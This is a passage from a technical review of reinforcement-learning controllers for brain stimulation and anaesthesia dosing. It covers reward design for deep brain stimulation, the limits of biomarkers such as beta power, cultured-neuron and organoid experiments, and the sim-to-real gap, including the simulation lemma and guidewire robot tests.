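$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

The bracket is the difference between the learner's new estimate, based on the reward $r$ and the next state $s'$, and its old one. With $\alpha = 0.5$, each update moves the old estimate halfway to the new one.

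A session usually took three to five hours and covered about 1,000 bursts. Across 17 networks, the learned waiting times agreed closely with the calculated ones (correlation 0.94). In 90% of 52 sessions, the learned timing evoked more spikes per burst than the random timing used during training. Almost all of the gain came from losing fewer chances to spontaneous bursts. The agreement with a separately calculated optimum, a check researchers can rarely make, is good evidence that the method works on living cells. However, the calculation assumes that the network's properties stay the same throughout the session, and those of living networks may change.

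### Holding a response steady while the network drifts

Wülfing, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Controlling Biological Neural Networks with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, dropped that assumption. In their cultures, the response to a given pulse drifted over tens of minutes for reasons they could not identify. They tested whether a learner could keep the number of evoked spikes at a chosen target for 10 to 17 hours, or about 3,500 trials.

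The learner chose both when to stimulate and which electrode to use, which gave it between 15 and 35 possible actions. Its state contained the strengths of recent evoked and spontaneous bursts and the time between the last two pulses. The reward was the negative distance from the target, so a perfect response scored zero, and a trial cut short by a spontaneous burst incurred a fixed penalty. An artificial neural network estimated the value of each action from only the latest 300 samples, roughly the last hour at the usual pace, so that outdated data would not distort its estimates as the living network changed.

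After learning, responses were closer to the target than under random stimulation in 27 of 29 networks. In the other two, the feedback became unstable. Wülfing and colleagues had also given the learner up to two electrodes that never evoked a response, and it learned to avoid them. In one network, it switched to shorter waits and a different electrode late in the session while the response stayed near the target, as expected if it were adapting to drift. But they did not run a frozen copy of the policy for comparison, so the experiment does not measure how much the continued learning helped.

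Random stimulation is also an easy baseline to beat. The Bernstein Center Freiburg's *Controlling Biological Neuronal Networks with Reinforcement Learning* reports that the learned controllers also beat a linear controller by a large margin. A stronger test would include a well-tuned conventional feedback controller, since Kumar and colleagues cite earlier work in which one held the probability of a response steady. The 29 networks were a favourable sample too, because the researchers left out cultures that fired in long trains of bursts and analysed only those whose recording site stayed active to the end.

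Another way to handle an unpredictable culture is to make it more regular. In the preprint *Reinforcement learning for closed-loop optimisation of spatiotemporal stimulation in patterned neuronal networks*, Maurer, Vasiliauskaite and colleagues used tiny channels to guide how neurons connected, and got responses that stayed stable for hours. They rewarded their learning algorithms for making activity travel clockwise around the network for as long as possible. Some were multi-armed bandits, which look for the best single action regardless of the current state. Others were contextual bandits, which could also consider earlier stimulation.

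All of them beat random stimulation. Earlier pulses affected some responses, and the contextual bandits used this for particular pairs of actions, but overall they did no better than the simpler bandits. A designer might therefore be able to leave stimulation history out of the state for a network this orderly. The same may not hold for a brain, because Maurer and colleagues built their networks to be stable.

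### When the tissue is the learner

In a widely reported organoid experiment, the living tissue is instead the controller, and an RL program trains it. UC Santa Cruz (2026) announced that its researchers had trained brain organoids to get better at cart-pole, a standard control problem in which the player moves a cart to keep a pole upright.

According to AZoLifeSciences, in *Lab-Grown Brain Tissue Masters a Classic Computing Benchmark* (2026), the software compares the organoid's average time over the last five attempts with its average over the previous 20 at the end of each attempt. If the organoid has not improved, the RL program chooses which neurons to stimulate as a training signal. *Brain Organoids Learn to Solve Tasks*, from Neuroscience News, reports that organoids succeeded 46% of the time with signals chosen this way and 4.5% with random ones. In *Organoid Training System and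 Methods*, the University of California gives a success rate of 23% when the adaptive training came in cycles and more than 45% when it was continuous.

The organoids had no disease and the program learned no treatment, so these figures do not show how well a medical controller would perform. The same is true of the cultures, described in the review *From microelectrode arrays to all-optical and multimodal neural interfaces*, that learned a simplified version of the video game Pong. But the cart-pole result is relevant to treatment, because if well-chosen pulses can change what tissue does, a treatment controller may also change the network it treats, perhaps in ways that its reward does not measure.

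### Tissue as a stand-in for a patient

The strongest reason to use tissue is that its noise, drift and variety are real. Kuzmina and colleagues added drift to their simulated brain, but they had to choose its form. In Freiburg, the drift came from the cells, and the learner had to cope with it even though nobody could explain it. Each culture also had its own connections and rhythms, so a method that worked in 27 of them had been tested against more variety than one that worked on 27 copies of the same equations.

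Tissue also speeds up epilepsy experiments. Untreated McGill slices had a seizure about every three minutes, and Guez puts the interval in living animals at roughly a hundred times that, or about five hours. A learner can therefore get far more feedback in an afternoon from a slice than from an animal. But it is then trained with frequent feedback, which it will not have in a patient whose seizures are days or weeks apart.

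Tissue is slower than a computer. At the pace of the Freiburg trials, the 2.4 million steps that Kuzmina and colleagues gave each algorithm would take between nine and sixteen months of continuous stimulation, and the cultures in those trials were only about three to five weeks old when used. Researchers also cannot reset tissue. Methods that learn from a few thousand trials or from existing recordings therefore suit it much better than methods that need millions of trials.

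The more serious limits are medical. A slice contains only a small part of the circuit that produces seizures in a person, and a culture of separated cortical cells contains none of it. Like the simulated brains, neither preparation has movement, speech or mood to observe. In the McGill experiments, the only penalty for stimulation was the 0.04 that Guez chose, because the slice had no side effects from which to learn a better figure. Damage to the tissue can also go unmeasured. Kumar and colleagues used one-sided pulses, as the SAC policy did in simulation, and they acknowledge that their model of the task cannot capture damage to neurons.

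Slice experiments may also fail to show the main benefit of a learned policy, because a fixed rate of one pulse a second worked in almost every slice and left little room for improvement. Panuccio and colleagues think a single fixed setting is unlikely to work well across patients, so a controller that adjusts to the individual could improve on it more in people than in the dish.

None of the slice, culture or spheroid experiments described here went on to use its trained controller in a living animal or person. Guez expected no major technical obstacle to work in animals, but thought it would require much more data and a safe way to collect it. In 2025, Sadeghi and colleagues still listed tests in epileptic animals as future work. In *Adaptive closed loop deep brain stimulation using reinforcement learning*, an RL algorithm searched for good stimulation settings directly in living rodents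 and needed no model of the brain. That experiment supports learning in a living brain, but does not test whether a policy learned in a dish would still work there.

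## Choosing what the controller measures, adjusts and is rewarded for

A developer can read every variable in a simulated brain, but a controller in a patient gets only what an electrode or another sensor can pick up. Several simulated DBS controllers, for example, have relied on the thalamic error index, which no sensor can supply.

### Why the error index cannot leave the simulation

The error index compares the pulses that reach the thalamus from the cortex with the thalamus's responses. The timing of the cortical pulses is known exactly in a simulation, because the simulation generates them, but Carter and colleagues point out that it can't be known in a patient.

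Recording from the thalamus would not solve the problem. In *Towards model-based control of Parkinson's disease*, Steven Schiff explains that inhibition from the inner globus pallidus and excitation from the cortex enter the equation for a thalamic neuron's voltage only as a sum, $-I_{GPi\to Th} + I_{SM}$. A rise in voltage could therefore mean less inhibition or more excitation, and a program that estimates both from the voltage splits the change equally between them. Schiff could track one current by assuming that it varied much more than the other, but his estimate of the other was then poor.

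A frozen policy no longer uses its reward, so a developer could still use the index as a reward during training. But Gao and colleagues also made the index an input to the controller, so their policy could not run in a real patient.

One workaround is to feed real recordings into a simulated thalamus. Guo, Rubin and colleagues (2008) did this in *Thalamocortical Relay Fidelity Varies Across Subthalamic Nucleus Deep Brain Stimulation Protocols*, combining recordings from the inner globus pallidus of one healthy monkey and two with induced parkinsonism with artificial cortical pulses at about 20 a second. The simulated thalamus made more errors with signals from the parkinsonian monkeys, and DBS restored normal performance only when it was strong enough to relieve their symptoms. The error score therefore tracked a real treatment effect, but it cannot show whether a monkey's own thalamus relayed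 its movement signals.

The index has also made studies hard to compare. *Closed-Loop Deep Brain Stimulation with Reinforcement Learning and Neural Simulation* (Cho, Lin and colleagues, 2024) reported that its best learner used 67% less power than constant stimulation. Carter and colleagues tried to reproduce the setup but found no formula for the index in the paper. They got very different results with a formula from another study, so they compared their own controller only with constant stimulation.

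### A controller designed around measurable signals

Carter and colleagues replaced the error index with $S_{Gi}$, the synaptic conductance of neurons in the inner globus pallidus. In models of this family, it represents how strongly those neurons' spikes inhibit the thalamus. Every 100 milliseconds, the controller receives six numbers, each rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Four of them describe $S_{Gi}$: its standard deviation and three quantities called Hjorth parameters, which for a signal $x$ with rate of change $\dot{x}$ are

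$$A = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(x_i-\bar{x})^2, \qquad M = \sqrt{\frac{A(\dot{x})}{A(x)}}, \qquad C = \frac{M(\dot{x})}{M(x)}$$

Activity ($A$) is the size of the signal's fluctuations, mobility ($M$) is roughly how fast they are, and complexity ($C$) grows as the signal departs from a smooth wave. Activity is the square of the standard deviation, so two of the six inputs carry the same information. The fifth input is beta power in the voltages of the pallidal neurons. The sixth is the sample entropy of neural activity in the subthalamic nucleus. This entropy is low when the signal repeats itself, as it tends to in Parkinson's disease.

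The controller chooses a frequency between 0 and 185 pulses a second and an amplitude between 0 and 5,000 microamperes per square centimetre. Each pulse lasts 150 microseconds in one direction and 150 in the other, which balances the charge. The learned amplitudes do not correspond directly to settings on an implant, because they are currents per area of cell membrane, whereas clinicians set the current at the electrode in milliamperes. Converting one to the other requires a model of the electric field between the electrode and the cell, like the one in *Simulation of Closed-Loop Deep Brain Stimulation Control Schemes*.

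The learning algorithm is twin delayed deep deterministic policy gradient (TD3). One neural network, the actor, chooses the action, and others, the critics, estimate the return that will follow. An actor trained to please a single critic tends to find actions whose value the critic has overestimated. TD3 therefore trains two critics and uses the lower of their estimates when it calculates the value they should learn to predict:

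$$y = r + \gamma \min\left[Q_1(s',a'),\,Q_2(s',a')\right]$$

Here $s'$ is the next state and $a'$ is the action the actor chooses there, plus a little random noise to reduce the influence of any single unusually high estimate. TD3 also updates the actor less often than the critics, which makes learning more stable.

With frequency $f$ and amplitude $a$ in the units above, the reward works out as

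$$r = -0.68\,r_1 - 0.32\,r_2, \qquad r_2 = 0.85\,\frac{f}{185} + 0.15\,\frac{a}{5000}$$

The term $r_1$ is the power of $S_{Gi}$ between 1 and 20 hertz, which is higher in the diseased model than in the healthy one. The term $r_2$ penalises stimulation. Carter and colleagues chose the 0.85 by trial and error to discourage high frequencies, which they link to side effects. They do not say how they scaled $r_1$, so readers cannot tell from the weight of 0.68 how much $r_1$ counted.

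They trained the controller for at most 5,000 steps and compared it with constant stimulation at 130 pulses a second and 2,500 microamperes per square centimetre. The table also includes a constant setting that Gupta and colleagues later tried in the same type of model.

| Condition | Conductance power | Beta power | Stimulation current |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy model | 2,200 | 348,000 | none |
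| Diseased model, untreated | 3,140 | 896,000 | none |
| Constant, 130 pulses a second | 1,360 | 361,000 | 494 |
| Carter and colleagues' policy | 1,260 | 336,000 | 341 |
| Constant, 155 pulses a second | not reported | 189,951 | 216 |

Compared with the first constant setting, the policy lowered conductance power by 7.35% and beta power, which was not in the reward, by 6.93%. Carter and colleagues also report that it used 31% less stimulation power, but they measured root-mean-square current. Electrical power rises with the square of the current, so through the same resistance the saving would be about 52%. They trained and tested the policy on the same model, and no patient took part.

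All of the saving came from weaker pulses. The policy averaged 135 pulses a second, slightly more than the constant setting it was compared with, but only 1,690 microamperes per square centimetre. A developer could have tried weaker constant pulses without any learning, and Gupta and colleagues' constant setting, at 1,000 microamperes per square centimetre, had lower beta power and lower current than the learned policy. Gupta and colleagues did not report that setting's conductance power, and Carter and colleagues' reward would have penalised its higher frequency, so the comparison does not prove that the learner failed at its own task. But it does mean the policy's gain over a single constant setting is not evidence that changing the stimulation ten times a second helps.

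Gupta and colleagues suspect that the 100-millisecond steps were part of the problem. In their tests, power estimates from less than 500 milliseconds of signal were too unreliable for distinguishing better settings from worse ones. A 100-millisecond window holds little more than one cycle of a 13-hertz rhythm and a tenth of a cycle at 1 hertz, the lowest frequency included in the reward. Carter and colleagues proposed trying 20-millisecond steps. These would let the controller react faster but would make the power estimates even less reliable unless the controller also kept a longer stretch of past signal.

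### Whether an electrode can supply these signals

Carter and colleagues say that a clinical electrode could supply $S_{Gi}$ because its recordings reveal when pallidal neurons spike. Guo and colleagues show what the calculation requires. They set each neuron's contribution to 1 whenever it spiked, then let it decay:

$$\frac{ds}{dt} = -0.04\,s \quad \text{(per millisecond, between spikes)}$$

The contribution falls by almost two-thirds in 25 milliseconds, so the result depends on the time of every spike. Guo and colleagues had those times because they recorded single neurons with fine microelectrodes. The much larger contacts on a DBS lead record a local field potential, the combined activity of many neurons. Gerster, Waterstraat and colleagues (2025) say in *Beyond beta rhythms* that such recordings mainly capture rhythms instead of spikes. Implants also sample slowly. At 250 samples a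 second, readings are four milliseconds apart, while a spike lasts about one millisecond.

The location of the inputs is another obstacle. Five of the six come from the inner globus pallidus and the sixth from the subthalamic nucleus, where the controller also stimulates. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that sensing in one region while stimulating another is not yet common in clinical practice and would take two electrodes, though they suggest that recording farther from the pulses could give a cleaner signal. But each extra electrode adds surgical risk, and Schiff, Gorzelic and Sinha (2011), in *A cruise control for Parkinson's disease*, made it a principle never to put more than one in the brain. They designed a controller in simulation around the output of the inner globus pallidus, but left as the next step the sensors a real device would need to estimate that output.

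The controller may not need the exact value of $S_{Gi}$. The reward uses only its slow fluctuations, and an electrode in the globus pallidus might pick up similar rhythms without resolving single spikes. Gupta and colleagues averaged the voltages of the ten simulated neurons before calculating beta power, and used single-neuron readings only for the comparison in the table. The averaged voltage is closer to what an electrode records, and a developer could retrain Carter and colleagues' controller on a signal of this kind. But the claim that the present controller uses only measurable signals is too strong until someone records spikes and field potentials together in the globus pallidus and shows that the field potentials predict the $S_{Gi}$ calculated from the spikes.

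### A reward with no target

The reward always improves as conductance power falls, even when the power is already below its healthy value. The power is 2,200 in the healthy model and 3,140 in the diseased one. The learned policy lowers it to 1,260, so on this measure the treated brain is as far from normal as the untreated one, with each differing from the healthy value by 940.

Pushing the measure below its healthy value may be harmless. Constant stimulation at 130 pulses a second also pushes it well below, to 1,360, and DBS at about that frequency helps real patients. If DBS works by making the inhibition of the thalamus steady, a successful treatment could lower the measure below its healthy value without causing harm. Beta power under the policy was also within 4% of its healthy value.

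But one of Schiff's simulations shows that removing all of the fluctuation in inhibition can fail to restore the thalamic relay, even in a model where that fluctuation causes the disease. Schiff modelled a single, very simplified thalamic cell under fluctuating inhibition, then added stimulation that filled every gap and made the inhibition perfectly steady. A steady signal has no power between 1 and 20 hertz, so it would get the best possible score on $r_1$. Yet only about half of the simulated movement signals got through, because the strong inhibition made the cell less responsive. Stimulation that instead followed an estimate of the cell's readiness to fire restored most of the missing signals and used about half the stimulation energy.

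### How beta power can fall without the patient improving

Beta power is a more practical signal than conductance because commercial implants already measure it in the subthalamic nucleus, but it is only loosely related to symptoms. Gerster and colleagues pooled recordings from 119 patients and found a correlation of 0.24 between the strength of low beta rhythms and the severity of movement symptoms off medication, which explains about 6% of the variation between patients. Earlier studies had a median of 13 patients and conflicting results, with 17 correlations that were significant and 22 that were not. Gerster and colleagues calculate that a stable result needs more than 100 patients. A review, *Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson's Disease*, puts the share of variation explained higher, at 17% to 20%.

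A controller has to follow changes within one person, so comparisons between patients are not enough. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2026) studied these changes in *Device-embedded accelerometry complements neural signals for tracking parkinsonian motor states*. They collected more than 1,900 hours of brain recordings from 11 patients going about their daily lives, while wrist monitors scored slowness and dyskinesia every two minutes. Before stimulation began, total low beta power was almost uncorrelated with slowness (average correlation −0.08).

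The reason seems to be that total beta power combines the beta rhythm itself, which appears as a peak in the spectrum, with background activity spread over all frequencies. As slowness got worse, the rhythm became stronger and the background weaker, so the two partly cancelled out. The rhythm alone had a correlation of 0.26 with slowness. A learner rewarded for lowering total beta power might therefore succeed by lowering the background, even though a weaker background went with worse slowness in these patients. These are only correlations, so nobody knows whether lowering the background would itself cause harm.

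Liu, Yao and colleagues found that the rhythm followed symptoms less closely once stimulation was on. The rhythm is therefore least informative when the controller most depends on it, and data from untreated patients will overstate how well the reward tracks symptoms.

A learner can also get credit for a change it did not cause. *Long‐Term Stability of Spatial Distribution and Peak Dynamics of Subthalamic Beta Power* followed 33 patients for up to 44 months and found that beta power was fairly stable overall, but the frequency of its peak shifted substantially in some hemispheres. If the peak drifts out of the narrow band a device monitors, the measured power falls even though the disease has not changed. Some patients may have no usable signal. The review reports that 65.2% of patients in the main trial of Medtronic's device had elevated activity on both sides of the brain, even with slightly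 lower frequencies included, while other studies found detection rates of 78% to 95% off medication.

Beta power also doesn't capture everything that matters to patients. *Activity-dependent adaptive deep brain stimulation improves gait in Parkinson's disease* describes a man who had used beta-based adaptive stimulation for about three months, with settings refined over several visits. He was satisfied overall but still had trouble walking. Walking problems can even need different stimulation from other symptoms. *Proceedings of the 13th annual deep brain stimulation think tank* describes work in which stimulation at 60 pulses a second reduced freezing, in which a person's feet suddenly seem stuck to the floor, but did not improve slowness, tremor or the overall movement score. At 140 pulses a second, both freezing and the overall score improved. A controller rewarded only for reducing freezing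 could therefore choose a frequency that leaves a patient's tremor untreated.

Beta power can be good enough for controlling a threshold device and still be a poor reward for a learning controller. Adaptive devices that rely on it work about as well as constant stimulation, perhaps partly because their fixed rules and limits restrict what they can do. A learning controller searches a much larger set of actions for ones that lower beta power, so it is more likely to find one that does so without helping the patient.

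### Target ranges, symptom scores and limits on side effects

One remedy is to stop increasing the reward once the biomarker is low enough. Gao and colleagues gave 100 points when the error index and beta power were both below set thresholds, 1 point when only one was, and −1 when neither was. Going further below the thresholds earned nothing extra, but there was no penalty for going much too low. The learner also got no signal that it was moving in the right direction until it crossed a threshold.

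A range with two ends addresses both problems. If $x$ is the biomarker and $L$ and $U$ are the lower and upper limits, the penalty could be

$$r_1 = \max(0,\; L-x,\; x-U)$$

This is zero inside the range and grows steadily outside it. Choosing the limits is the hard part. With a narrow range centred on the healthy model's conductance power, Carter and colleagues' policy would score no better than leaving the disease untreated. Constant stimulation would score only slightly better, though it resembles a treatment that works. A more sensible range would come from periods when the patient moves well on treatment, and clinicians would have to revise it as the signal changes. A range also makes RL less necessary, since a conventional controller can follow a target too. In *Simulation of Closed-Loop Deep Brain Stimulation Control Schemes*, controllers that responded to the current error and its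 accumulated total kept beta power closer to its target, while using less power, than the simpler threshold rules already tested in patients.

If the biomarker itself is misleading, no range can help, which is the argument for basing the reward directly on symptoms. Many implants already contain an accelerometer, a motion sensor housed with the pulse generator in the chest. Liu, Yao and colleagues found that it predicted slowness and dyskinesia better than the brain signals did, with stimulation on or off. The comparison favours the accelerometer somewhat, because the wrist monitors that supplied the "true" scores also measure movement. Dyskinesia is itself movement, so a learner rewarded simply for more movement could score well by overtreating the patient. The reward would need separate scores for slowness and dyskinesia, and even then it would miss speech and mood.

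Patients can report those problems themselves. Busch and colleagues asked eight patients to rate their symptoms at home during two weeks of constant and two weeks of adaptive stimulation. Overall well-being was significantly better with adaptive stimulation, but the improvement in movement fell just short of significance (p = 0.058). The patients knew which treatment they were getting, so their expectations may have affected the ratings. A learner that relied on such ratings could learn from those expectations.

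Symptom scores also arrive slowly. A wrist monitor needs two minutes to produce one score. In that time, a controller that acts every 100 milliseconds takes 1,200 actions, and the score does not show which of them helped. Researchers at Duke University have used scores from the end of each treatment session, which take even longer to arrive. A practical compromise is to let a fast biomarker guide the moment-to-moment adjustments, and to use symptom scores to check the biomarker's target range and change it if necessary.

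The reward has to account for side effects separately, because a simulated brain doesn't show side effects such as slurred speech. Carter and colleagues tried to do this with a frequency penalty, but it had little effect. At the policy's average settings, $r_2$ is 0.671, compared with 0.672 for constant stimulation. The policy used slightly higher frequencies but offset them with weaker pulses. A larger weight might have lowered the frequency, but nothing in the simulation shows how large the weight should be. The evidence on walking also suggests that penalizing frequency could improve one symptom at the expense of others.

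Where clinicians know which settings cause harm, a fixed limit is safer than a penalty because it rules those settings out. With a penalty, the learner can still use them if the biomarker improves enough to outweigh the penalty. Gao and colleagues fixed the average frequency at 45 pulses a second before training, so their learner controlled only the timing of the pulses. The learned pattern lowered the error index and beta power much more than evenly spaced pulses at the same frequency, although evenly spaced pulses at 180 a second lowered both further.

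Limits also reduce the harm a wrong biomarker can cause, as when Busch and colleagues lowered the upper limit for a patient whose dyskinesia had made the biomarker misleading. But tight limits leave a learning controller less room to improve treatment. If a patient can tolerate only a narrow range of settings, a well-chosen constant setting may already provide most of the benefit.

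## How a patient differs from the model, and what the difference costs

Even with a well-chosen reward, a controller can fail if the patient responds to treatment differently from the model. Some differences do almost no harm because the controller corrects for them during treatment, but others can make a policy that succeeds in most simulated runs fail in most real ones.

### Where the differences lie

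Liu and colleagues sort the causes of the sim-to-real gap by the part of the RL problem they affect: observation, action, dynamics (how the patient's state changes) or reward. The propofol study by Moore and colleagues has an example of each.

- **Observation.** Activity in the facial muscles can contaminate the scalp recording and raise the BIS although the patient is no closer to waking.
- **Action.** In the simulation, the pump always delivers the chosen dose. In one volunteer, an incorrectly set pump cut a control period of about 30 minutes to 17 after someone loaded a fresh syringe.
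- **Dynamics.** One volunteer's BIS stayed below the model's prediction for most of a half-hour period, which suggests that propofol affected this person more strongly than the model assumed.
- **Reward.** The reward penalised any distance from the target BIS, which discouraged overshoot, and the policy took about 12.5 minutes to bring on anaesthesia. An anaesthetist would give a large first dose and deal with any overshoot afterwards.

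*Physical AI* (2026) adds that training may not cover the starting conditions and tasks a robot meets. A policy trained on a healthy young man has the same problem with a frail patient. Each cause needs its own remedy, so a developer has to identify the cause before changing anything. Training on a wider range of drug sensitivities, for example, would not have fixed the pump.

### Wrong parameters, missing mechanisms and change over time

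A model's dynamics can be wrong because a parameter has the wrong value or because the model leaves out a mechanism. Patients also change, so a model that fits today may not fit next year.

One parameter can matter a lot. Moore and colleagues gave the same single dose to three simulated patients who differed only in $k_{e0}$, the constant that sets how quickly propofol in the blood reaches the brain.

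| $k_{e0}$ (per minute) | Lowest BIS | Time of lowest BIS |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1275 (25% below usual) | 76.5 | 2.83 minutes |
| 0.17 (usual) | 64.3 | 2.58 minutes |
| 0.2125 (25% above usual) | 54.4 | 2.42 minutes |

After a single dose, the concentration in the blood soon falls as the drug spreads into other tissues. With a higher $k_{e0}$, more of the drug reaches the brain before that happens, so the peak effect is stronger. The timing of the peak changed by only 25 seconds, but its depth changed by 22 BIS points, more than the 20 points between the two targets in the volunteer study (40 and 60).

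The 25% variation used in training left out some of the 18 healthy volunteers whose data Moore and colleagues used, and sick patients vary more. The volunteers' $k_{e0}$ ranged from 0.08 to 0.25 per minute. At a steady blood concentration, the drug level in the brain would take 8.7 minutes to close half its gap with the blood level at the low end of that range, and 2.8 minutes at the high end.

Better data can reduce errors of this kind. The model that supplied the other transfer rates was based on 24 healthy adults, while a 2018 model was based on about 1,000 people of widely varying ages and body sizes, according to *Structured Hybrid Mechanistic Models for Robust Estimation of Time-Dependent Intervention Outcomes* (2026).

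The model used by Moore and colleagues did not include natural sleep, and more data on $k_{e0}$ would not have fixed that. When they raised the BIS target from 40 to 60 in eight volunteers, the controller correctly stopped the pump and waited for the BIS to rise. But five of the volunteers apparently fell into natural sleep, which also lowers the BIS. In one of them, the BIS stayed near 40 for ten minutes while the model predicted a rise to almost 87. That volunteer woke as soon as a clinician spoke and briefly shook their shoulder.

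*Revealing the Challenges of Sim-to-Real Transfer in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Lin and Sun, 2025) describes how, if the measured state leaves out something important, the same state can lead to different results in simulation and in reality, as when a robot walks on snow instead of dry ground. Similarly, a patient with a BIS of 40 can have a lot of propofol in the brain or just be asleep, and no value of $k_{e0}$ makes the model right in both cases.

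A patient can change over minutes or years. During an operation, an incision can raise the BIS, while the opioid remifentanil, given alongside propofol, can make it lower than expected. The model's prediction errors also changed over time within individual volunteers. In Parkinson's disease, each dose of medication wears off and the disease progresses, so a model fitted soon after surgery gradually becomes out of date.

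The body also reacts to an implant. *Autonomous Robotic Navigation for Endovascular Brain-Computer Interface Access* (Robertshaw, Qi and colleagues, 2026) notes that scar tissue can gradually weaken the signal from electrodes touching the brain's surface. It also cites studies in which electrodes inside a vein gave stable recordings in ten people, some of whom had had the implant for up to five years. If scarring weakened the recording from a DBS lead, a controller that reads beta power could respond as if the treatment had worked and reduce the stimulation.

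### How small errors add up

The *simulation lemma*, a standard result in RL, limits how far a policy's value in the model can be from its value in the real system. It begins with the error in a single step. Let $P(s' \mid s,a)$ be the real probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and let $\hat P$ be the model's probability. The lemma assumes that for every state and action

$$\sum_{s'} \left| P(s' \mid s,a) - \hat P(s' \mid s,a) \right| \le \varepsilon$$

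This sum, called the L1 distance, runs from 0 to 2. Half of it is the share of probability that the model assigns to the wrong next states. If rewards lie between 0 and $R$ and the model's reward is never wrong by more than $\varepsilon_R$, then any policy's real value $V$ and its value in the model $\hat V$ satisfy

$$\left| V - \hat V \right| \le \frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon R}{2(1-\gamma)^2} + \frac{\varepsilon_R}{1-\gamma}$$

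*Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026) gives an equivalent statement. The first term follows from a worst case. At each step, up to $\varepsilon/2$ of the probability goes to the wrong state. At worst, one of the two states yields the maximum reward forever, for a total of $R/(1-\gamma)$, and the other yields nothing. The same error can recur at every later step, which multiplies the loss by another $1/(1-\gamma)$.

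Suppose that $\gamma = 0.99$, $R = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, so that the model misplaces just half a percent of the probability at each step. With no error in the reward, the bound is

$$\frac{0.99 \times 0.01 \times 1}{2 \times 0.01^2} = 49.5$$

The highest possible value is 100, so the lemma allows a policy that looks perfect in the model to be only about half as good in the patient.

An error of 0.01 in the reward would add only 1 to the bound. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) attributes the difference to the effective horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is roughly how many steps ahead the return counts. The effect of dynamics errors on the bound grows with the square of this horizon, while the effect of reward errors grows only in proportion to it. But a reward based on a poor biomarker can be wrong by much more than 0.01, so reward errors can still matter.

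The bound is loose partly because the usual proof counts some of the same error more than once. With the numbers above, it allows the model's predictions and the real outcomes to have nothing in common after 200 steps. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, show that the two distributions must still overlap by at least $(1-\varepsilon/2)^{200}$, or about 37%. For exact rewards between 0 and 1, their bound is

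$$\left| V - \hat V \right| \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\varepsilon/2)}$$

This gives 33.1 instead of 49.5. They also prove that no smaller bound holds in every case, using an example with one good state and one bad state. The real system stays in the good state for ever, while the model has a small chance at each step of falling permanently into the bad state. Patients often recover from small errors in treatment, so the actual loss may be far below even this bound.

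The L1 distance also ignores how far apart two outcomes are. If the model is certain that the BIS will be 50 and it turns out to be 51, the distance is 2, the same as if the patient had woken up. Nobody could measure $\varepsilon$ in a patient for every state and action, because that would mean trying dangerous doses.

Developers usually want to know how much worse a policy trained on the model is than the best possible policy for the patient. Lobel and Parr show that this loss can be up to twice the bound, because the model may overestimate the trained policy and underestimate the best one. In the example, twice the bound is 66 out of 100, which is far too large to show that a controller is safe.

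The lemma is more useful as a warning about long horizons. Moore and colleagues trained their controller with $\gamma = 0.69$, for which the same one-step error gives a bound of only about 1% of the highest possible value. But a dose has roughly its greatest effect after two and a half minutes, and with five-second steps, a reward that far away counts for less than a fifty-thousandth of an immediate one. A small $\gamma$ therefore lowers the bound by leaving later harm out of the calculation, without protecting the patient from it.

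The survey gives a version of the lemma for models learned from records. This version uses the average error over the recorded data and adds a second term that grows as the new policy departs from the one that produced the data. A simulator learned from hospital records may therefore predict the effects of clinicians' usual doses well but be unreliable for doses they avoided. Because errors accumulate, some researchers train on learned models only in runs of fewer than ten steps.

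### Measuring the gap

The most direct way to measure the effect of this difference is to run the same policy in simulation and in the real system. Guidewire navigation is a clear example, although it is a surgical task rather than a dosing problem. To remove a clot from the brain, a doctor steers a thin wire through the arteries, usually from the groin. In *Clinician-AI Collaboration in Endovascular Neurointerventions*, Fischer, Robertshaw and colleagues (2026) trained a policy entirely in simulation to push and turn the wire from the main artery above the heart into one of two arteries on the right side of the neck. Without further training, the policy then controlled a robot in a 3D-printed copy of the same patient's vessels.

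The policy succeeded in 81% of simulated runs but only 23% of 200 physical runs. Its training had not included the friction of the printed vessels or the robot's delays. Successful runs took a median of about a minute, which leads Fischer and colleagues to suspect that the policy handled short stretches well but that small errors built up along the 425-millimetre route. The overall success rate does not show how much of the drop came from friction, delay or errors in tracking the wire. It also does not show how well the policy would work in a patient, because the printed vessels had no blood flow or pulse, and living arteries could be easier or harder to navigate.

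The gap is sometimes smaller. In *Learning Expert Strategy for Autonomous Robotic Endovascular Intervention via Decoupled Procedural Execution* (2026), a guidewire policy succeeded in over 96% of simulated runs and in 18 of 20 runs in a silicone model kept near body temperature. Robertshaw and colleagues tested policies on two sections of a route through the veins of the head, both in the vessels used for training and in a second person's vessels.

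| Section of the route | Vessels | Simulation | Physical model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer | Training | 85.6% | 80% |
| Longer | New | 42.0% | 40% |
| Shorter | Training | 98.4% | 80% |
| Shorter | New | 91.6% | 80% |

Each physical result comes from only five runs, so one more failure would lower the success rate by 20 points. The simulated results come from 250 runs each and show a larger problem, because the policy's success rate on the longer section fell by 44 points when the simulation switched to a new person's vessels.

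Robertshaw and colleagues also trained a program to warn of failures. In simulation, it detected at least 99% of them and gave false alarms in no more than 6.7% of successful runs. In the physical model, its risk estimate often passed the 50% warning threshold even during successful runs. Safety monitors can therefore have their own sim-to-real gap, which matters for any device that uses one to trigger a fallback controller, a simple and already trusted treatment setting.

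Comparing success rates in simulated and physical tests is informative only if the tests are otherwise alike. In Robertshaw, Fischer and colleagues (2026), *Toward Safe Autonomous Robotic Endovascular Interventions using World Models*, the simulated tests used vessels that were new to the policy, while the physical model was a copy of one from its training set. The policy succeeded in 58% of simulated runs and 68% of physical ones, but this difference doesn't show that the physical task was easier.

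The propofol study allows a rough comparison between simulation and people. In simulation, the BIS was within five points of its target for a median of 82.4% of the time. For the 15 volunteers, the median calculated from their individual results is 76.1%, but the paper's summary gives 85.5%. Control was therefore about 6 percentage points worse in people or 3 better, depending on which figure is used. The conditions also differed. The simulated sessions lasted four hours and included random surgical disturbances, while the volunteers were healthy and had about an hour of steady control.

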